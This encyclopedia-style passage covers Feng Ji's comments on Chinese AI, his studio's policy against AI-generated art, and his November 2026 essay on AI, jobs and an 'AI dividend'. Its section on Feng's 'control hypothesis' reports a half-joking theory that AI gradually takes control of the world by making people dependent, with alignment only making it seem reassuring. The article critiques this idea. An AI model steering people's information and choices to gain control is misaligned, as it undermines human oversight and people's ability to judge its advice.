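In July 2026, Feng reportedly commented on DeepSeek's founder again. According to a headline on the Chinese games site 3DM, he praised remarks by Liang late one night with the words "This is the Chinese story". It is unclear which remarks he meant. A transcript of a four-hour talk by Liang to investors has circulated in the industry, but neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it, and the forged reply of 2025 is a reason for caution. In the transcript, Liang says that the founders did not set out to make as much money as possible or to list the company on the stock market, and that a shared vision holds it together rather than performance targets. If this was the text Feng had read, it is easy to see why it would appeal to him, given his 2007 essay on capital and games.

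That summer his own studio was keeping generative AI out of the art for its next game, Black Myth: Zhong Kui. On 10 August Yang Qi, the art director of the series, posted on Weibo about Christopher Nolan's film *The Odyssey*, and a fan asked how much AI could speed up work on the game. 3DM's *杨奇谈《黑神话：钟馗》开发进度 暂不用AI坚持手搓！* (2026) gives his full reply. Yang wrote that the design and asset stages would stay away from AI-generated content (assets are the models, textures and other material used to build a game). He said this was not hostility and half-jokingly described it as standing the last watch properly. He added that Nolan was thriving with even older techniques, that no last bus was so important that one had to catch it, and that there would be plenty of time for AI later.

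Yang used Nolan much as Feng had used Nintendo two years earlier, as a famous example of success with old methods while competitors adopted new ones. The studio's policy therefore fits the advice about 95 points, and it need not conflict with Feng's awe at Seedance. If AI makes competent images abundant, a slow and distinctive game may become more valuable. Tang drew a similar lesson for video makers, who she thought would now need distinctive identities and stronger IP (established characters and brands).

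But Yang's reply was a short answer to a fan, and it falls short of a full ban on AI because it leaves out programming, testing, translation and marketing. 3DM pointed out that it applied to one game and to the team's current thinking. The policy also requires a lot of artists' time, since the characters in Wukong alone had taken them years. Whether players will notice the difference and pay for it won't be clear until the game is finished.

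### Why people listened

Feng had no standing in AI research, and reporters introduced him as the producer of a hugely popular game. Sixth Tone quoted his verdict on Seedance without naming him, identifying him only as the producer of Black Myth. The game was already a source of national pride, and Afra lists its success among the things people took as signs that China's fortunes were turning. In early 2025 the Chinese press also grouped Game Science and DeepSeek with four other young companies as the "Six Little Dragons" of Hangzhou. Liang's silence helped too, because journalists who wanted a Chinese voice on DeepSeek had to look elsewhere, and Feng offered them a short list in plain language.

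There is a fair case that he was promoting national champions. The AI products and the founder he is known for praising are all Chinese. He counted being Chinese as an achievement in itself, alongside power and price, and the reported comment of July 2026 again presented a company's story as the nation's. Afra describes a long tradition in which Chinese people treat technical success as an answer to past humiliation, and Feng's phrase fits that tradition. He also had a business connection with ByteDance, whose subsidiary had bought Red Tides in 2019, but this is weak evidence of bias because Tencent, one of ByteDance's main rivals, is a shareholder in his studio.

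Feng's specific comments support the view that he was an informed user. He compared R1 with a named American competitor on points that others could check, and his ranking of Seedance matched later assessments by people who had no reason to flatter China. He also had experience with video, having edited Wukong's first trailer himself. He admitted that the product left him a little lost, which someone who only wanted to promote it is unlikely to have said.

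People repeated the "national destiny" part of his post, but his judgement of the products deserves more trust than his judgement of what they meant for the country. He could learn from using R1 for a few days that it reasoned well and cost little, but not whether China would get enough chips, or whether factories and hospitals would put the model to good use.

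## The November 2026 essay on work, wealth and human worth

On 27 November 2026 Feng opened a personal account on the messaging app WeChat. Its first post was *The most important question of the post-AI era* (后AI时代最重要的问题), an essay of about 8,000 Chinese characters. The question is how society should regard people's worth once AI has replaced human labour on a large scale. The essay spread well beyond the games business. Two days later the blogger 土摩托 wrote about it in *冯骥《后 AI 时代最重要的问题》读后感* (2026) because it had taken over the blogger's social feed.

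Feng wrote the essay after a weekend of seemingly unrelated news. Grand Theft Auto VI had broken the sales record for any entertainment product, with first-day retail sales of about $3.79 billion. AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and there were rumours of progress on P versus NP, another famous problem, which was still unsolved in early December. That same week Feng was trying out browser games that people had made with Anthropic's new model Fable 5.2, and a few made him lose track of time. He wrote that all of this should have been cause for champagne, but that he slumped in his chair wondering what people would do if one day no job needed them.

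He defines the post-AI era, the period after AI's arrival, as a time when AI exceeds most human intelligence in most fields. The definition is fairly modest, since it doesn't require AI to outdo everyone at everything or have aims of its own.

### The control hypothesis

Before discussing work and wages, Feng suggests that AI may have been gradually taking control of the world for four years. The idea came up over a meal with a colleague, and he calls it a 暴论, roughly an outrageous claim. He names no starting event, but OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, four years before the essay.

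Feng compares AI to a parasite. A crude parasite kills its host, while a highly evolved one alters the host's reward circuits so that the host willingly feeds it. AI has no hands, but people buy its electricity, make its chips and supply its data because they benefit immediately, as when programmers work fewer late nights and managers save money. Later the reward turns into compulsion. Once a competitor has used AI to double its efficiency and halve its prices, a company has little real choice but to use it too, and hesitant countries likewise fear falling behind. Even someone determined to stop an "evil AI" ends up funding a stronger "good AI". By then power grids, banks and livelihoods all depend on computing, so shutting AI down would be like the host cutting off its own breath.

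Alignment, the work of training AI to behave as intended, offers no protection in this story. Feng writes that it only makes the system more reassuring. People who trust an obedient system let it filter their information, draft their plans and weigh the pros and cons. They still sign off on the decisions, but AI has already determined what they see first and which options they choose between.

Feng was at least half joking. He had written a mock academic paper on the idea with an AI and had an AI condense it for the essay, and he admits that AI also wrote the closing joke about how much he relies on it. The hypothesis is weak as a claim about control, because every step has an ordinary human motive, and if obedience counts as evidence of control, nothing an AI does could count against the hypothesis. It works better as a description of how competition makes people dependent, and it somewhat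 resembles the "internet trap" of Feng's 2007 essay. The remark about alignment is the strongest part, because a system can do everything its users ask and still leave them unable to judge its advice.

### From labour to capital

Friends often reassure Feng that every industrial revolution destroyed jobs and then created more. He used to tell himself the same. He changed his mind because workers who lost their jobs to machines could always move to work that needed more brainpower, from the fields to workshops and from assembly lines to offices, but now AI is taking over the brainwork. He sees no higher tier of "super-brainwork" that could take in several hundred million people.

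He also thinks people can't retrain fast enough. A new technology used to take twenty or thirty years to spread, so one generation could retire while the next learned something else. Today, when people take up a new occupation such as managing AI agents, their on-screen work is recorded and becomes training data, and a version or two later the model can do most of the job. Feng reckons that models learn new skills an order of magnitude faster than people can complete a certificate course, though he offers no measurement.

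Feng worries most that intelligence has, for the first time in history, left the body and turned from labour into capital. People sell labour by the hour, while capital is something an owner can buy and use, such as a machine. Knowledge and judgement used to exist only in living brains, which need sleep, fall ill, resign and die, and have a few good hours a day. A growing business therefore had to buy educated people's time, however stingy the boss. Feng thinks this limit supported the social contract in which ordinary people studied hard, acquired skills, earned an income and gained respect. Now anyone with land, a substation, racks of chips and cooling water can run intelligence around the clock and copy it without limit. In a company's accounts, 介心 explains, part of the wage bill becomes electricity and depreciation costs.

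"For the first time" is an exaggeration, because owners have long bought human know-how in the form of machines and software. But each of those products did a narrow job, and companies still needed people for the rest of the work. Feng's argument depends on models being general enough to do that work too.

### Will new work appear?

The news site Guancha published a long reply the next day, *谁拥有财富？* (2026). The reply praised Feng for asking who will own the wealth but argued that he had written off human labour too early. It distinguished completing a task from doing a job, and pointed out that work in construction, nursing, logistics or farming has physical limits that don't exist on a screen. It added that lower prices can create demand, since a small firm that could never afford a designer, a lawyer and a data analyst may now buy all three services.

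Feng had partly anticipated this. He expects new industries but doubts that they will contain many tasks that only people can do. If AI also meets the new demand, markets can keep growing while ordinary people's share of the growth shrinks. Guancha concedes that this could happen. Both sides refer to "Engels' pause", the period in early industrial Britain when output per worker rose much faster than real wages, and Feng reproduces a chart of it by the economic historian Robert Allen. The pause is a good precedent for workers waiting a long time for their share, but a poor one for the end of work, because factories still needed workers then.

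Studies from 2026 show some damage to employment, mostly for people starting out. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026) reports that Canada's national statistics agency found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests something else was at least partly responsible.

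In France, at least, employers seem to be keeping their existing staff and hiring fewer beginners. That fits Feng's fear that study no longer leads reliably to a job, but it doesn't show that people have nowhere left to go. Figures like these also mostly cover years when the models were much weaker than those of late 2026, so we can't learn much from them about a time when AI outdoes most people in most fields.

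### Judgement and responsibility

介心 accepts the claim about capital but objects to what the critic calls the essay's most widely shared sentence, which says that taste and judgement have replaced output as the scarcest thing. Feng probably didn't write it. The line is missing from his long passages on labour and on creators, and from the detailed summaries in 凤凰网's *冯骥发8000字长文谈AI* (2026) and 大河财立方's *冯骥发长文谈AI冲击* (2026). It also contradicts his argument, because he lists seasoned judgement among the abilities that machines have freed from the human brain. 介心 also criticises Feng for advising people to move up into taste and judgement, which only a few can do, but Feng argues that there is nothing higher to move up to.

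介心's other quotations are closer to the original. In 介心's version of Feng's best-known line, creative tools have become equal but the way of sharing the money has not. Feng also says in the full sentence that compute and access to audiences remain unequal, which matters for his forecast about entertainment.

介心 responds to the disputed line, whoever wrote it, by arguing that an AI can produce a hundred plans, pick the best and explain the choice, but loses nothing if the plan fails. On this view, people who will take the consequences are scarce. 介心 adds, harshly, that the judgement of employees replaced by AI was never worth much because their positions never gave it any consequences. Guancha makes a similar point about medicine, saying that AI can help a doctor read a scan, but a hospital can't hand all responsibility for treatment to a model.

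This may protect people only for a while. GeekPark's *面对AI，人类手里还有“什么牌”？* (2026) summarises a podcast discussion between the economists Alex Imas of the University of Chicago and Phil Trammell of Oxford. Imas explained the slow automation of law and accountancy partly by rules that require an accountable human. A job is also a chain of steps, and it can't be fully automated while AI fails at any one of them. But GeekPark concludes that such rules will give way once AI is far enough ahead of the old methods.

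Even while the rules last, they may not save many jobs. If AI reads the scans, one accountable doctor can sign off far more of them. People also need assets to bear a financial loss. Feng can take responsibility for a failed game because he owns part of a company, but most of his artists cannot. The argument that responsibility is scarce therefore leads back to the question of who owns things.

### Entertainment without a middle

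Many people saw the Fable 5.2 games as good news for small creators, since one person might soon be able to make an album, a film or a AAA game. Feng agrees that audiences will benefit, but he predicts that most people who make their living from such work will face a 末法时代, the Buddhist term for an age when the teaching has decayed.

He illustrates this with a thought experiment in which anyone could generate a game as good as World of Warcraft with one click. Feng thinks the official servers would be busier than ever, because there would be "too many choices, too little consensus". Players would return to the world where they have old comrades and shared memories, and the game would hardly need better graphics to keep them. When the supply of decent creative work grows a hundredfold and people's attention does not, they stick to familiar names, which take less effort and give them something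 to talk about with others. Feng says this has already happened in Chinese pop music, where new songs appear by the hundred thousand every day, but most of the singers who can fill stadiums nationwide started out ten or twenty years ago.

The music example is suggestive, but stadium singers have always needed years to build an audience, and Feng doesn't compare today's singers with earlier ones. World of Warcraft is also a convenient choice, because an MMO is worth more to a player when friends are there, and this matters much less in a single-player game. Feng's own career gives mixed evidence. Black Myth: Wukong showed that an outsider could still reach the top in 2024, but its hero was a character almost everyone in China already knew.

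Feng expects professionals below the giants to face competition from several directions. Millions of hobbyists will pay a monthly fee to make things for fun, whether or not they sell any. The few professionals who invent something new will have less time to earn from it, because a rival can feed a demo or even a promotional video to a model and start building a competing product. A company with the most users, the best recommendation system and the best model could also drop human creators and generate a song, a drama or a game for one person on the way home from work. Only emperors could once afford a private opera troupe, but Feng expects this kind of personal entertainment to become part of a basic subscription.

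According to 凤凰网's summary, that leaves two kinds of entertainment, which Feng calls "public rituals", controlled by a few giant franchises, and "private customisation" by AI. The mass market has no room for the creators in between, and private customers don't need them.

Guancha replies that the games industry became concentrated because big games cost so much to make. If AI cuts the cost tenfold, small games for particular tastes, niche communities and creators with their own following could fill the space between the giants and the private AI shows. This answers Feng's point about costs but not his point about copying, which was quick even before AI, as Game Science's own first mobile game showed.

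How much of the middle survives may depend on whether audiences care who made a thing. GeekPark reports that the economists expect goods valued because a living person provides them, such as live ballet or in-person counselling, to stay scarce and become relatively more valuable. This might help a designer with loyal fans, but probably not an anonymous artist at a mid-sized studio.

### The AI dividend

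Feng expects the same squeeze in programming, design, law and financial analysis. Economists call a split K-shaped when some people's fortunes rise while others' fall. Feng fears an "i-shaped" split, with a tiny group as the dot, everyone else as the stem, and no way up from the stem to the dot.

His answer is the AI dividend, an equal payment to everyone out of the extra wealth that AI makes by replacing human work. He justifies the payment as an inheritance. Models can write and program because people built up knowledge over thousands of years and billions of them put text, pictures and sound on the internet. Feng argues that anybody who uses and carries on human language therefore holds "original shares" in AI, like a founder's stake in a company before it goes public. Even if future models learn mostly from data they generate themselves, he says, they would still rest on mathematics,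 logic and programming languages that people created.

The scheme allows profit. Feng, who runs a company himself, says that scientists and entrepreneurs who take great risks deserve large rewards, but he objects to them claiming a human commons as permanent private property. He also keeps the official Chinese principle that pay according to work should be the main form of distribution, and denies that he wants to return to the "big pot", the Mao-era practice of paying everyone alike regardless of how much they worked.

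Feng admits that his idea resembles a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions. In his view, the difference is that people would be entitled to a dividend as heirs, rather than receiving a subsidy that technology giants hand out from pity. That is a little unfair to UBI, which most supporters would fund through taxes and treat as a right. The payment would look the same, and the difference would become real only if people held something they could enforce, such as shares or a legal claim on a fund.

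Feng's dividend is an answer to the question of distribution, so 介心 is wrong to say that he raised the question but did not and could not answer it. The proposal does, however, lack a plan for carrying it out. The detailed reports of it mention no rate, no measurable base and no body to collect the money. Guancha asks whether the money would come from a tax on AI companies' profits, a tax on the gains from automation, or public ownership of shares or computing centres, and what would happen if companies moved their profits abroad.

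If the dividend fund took in 1 trillion yuan a year, a figure used here only for illustration, each of China's 1.4 billion people would receive about 714 yuan a year. Paying everyone 1,000 yuan a month would take 16.8 trillion yuan a year. Feng's argument about dignity depends on payments closer to 1,000 yuan a month, since nobody could stop working for 714 yuan a year.

The tax base is also hard to define. To tax the wealth a company gains by replacing people with AI, an official would have to estimate what it would have paid those people. That is possible when a firm dismisses eighty of its hundred staff, but much harder when a new studio has never hired any artists.

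It is also unclear who "everyone" is. If AI draws on the inheritance of all humanity, a farmer in Kenya has the same claim as a programmer in Hangzhou, and the trillion yuan comes to roughly 120 yuan each. But Feng's language about pay according to work comes from Chinese policy, and a Chinese government could hardly tax Anthropic for the games he enjoyed. According to TMTPost, relaying Beijing News, his condition for sharing the long-term gains is that general AI becomes infrastructure that decides everybody's fate. He doesn't explain how to tell when that has happened.

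Guancha also corrects his description of AI as a kind of public good. Economists use that term for things that nobody can be stopped from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. AI companies charge for access, and computing power runs short, so "public infrastructure" is the better description. Societies have usually regulated infrastructure such as electricity and controlled its prices rather than giving everyone money.

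Guancha would instead give people ownership as well as income, through pension funds, public investment funds or shares held by society. Otherwise a few people would own the machines and everyone else would live on payments from them, which Guancha regards as a gentler version of the future Feng wants to avoid. GeekPark noted in June 2026 that many of the most valuable AI companies were not listed on any stock market, an obstacle to this approach because ordinary savers couldn't buy into them through an index fund. It also argued that if free, open models stay only six to nine months behind the best ones, AI will become more like electricity, with gains spread across the economy. This may help ordinary people more than a small dividend would.

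Public ownership fits Feng's talk of shares better than his own proposal does. It also has a practical advantage, because a fund that owns part of a company receives its share of the profits without anyone having to work out which profits came from replacing people.

### Not having to be useful

The last part of the essay is about human worth. Over the past year, Feng writes, he has seen friends who loved their work watch AI finish in minutes what used to take them weeks. They first felt anxious and empty rather than relieved. He blames a habit of measuring people by exam scores, salary and rank, which makes little sense once machines do most of the production. People, in his words, can only be the purpose of production and never its means. Once they receive the dividend, some might build spaceships or write novels with AI's help, while others sit in the sun, play games or learn a craft that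 earns nothing. He calls this the freedom of not having to prove to others that you are "useful". According to Guancha, he closes with a reference to the *Communist Manifesto* and a promise that an age of free development for everyone will come.

介心 likes the sentiment but considers it useless, because people can stop proving their usefulness only if somebody else pays their bills. The critic compares Feng, a rich employer, to a landlord telling a tenant that money doesn't matter.

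Feng would presumably agree about the bills, which are the reason for the dividend. His claim also applies only once AI has replaced most human labour and wiped out the differences between what individuals can produce. The difficulty is that until then, pay according to work remains the main rule, and a designer who loses her job next year will still have to prove herself useful to the next employer.
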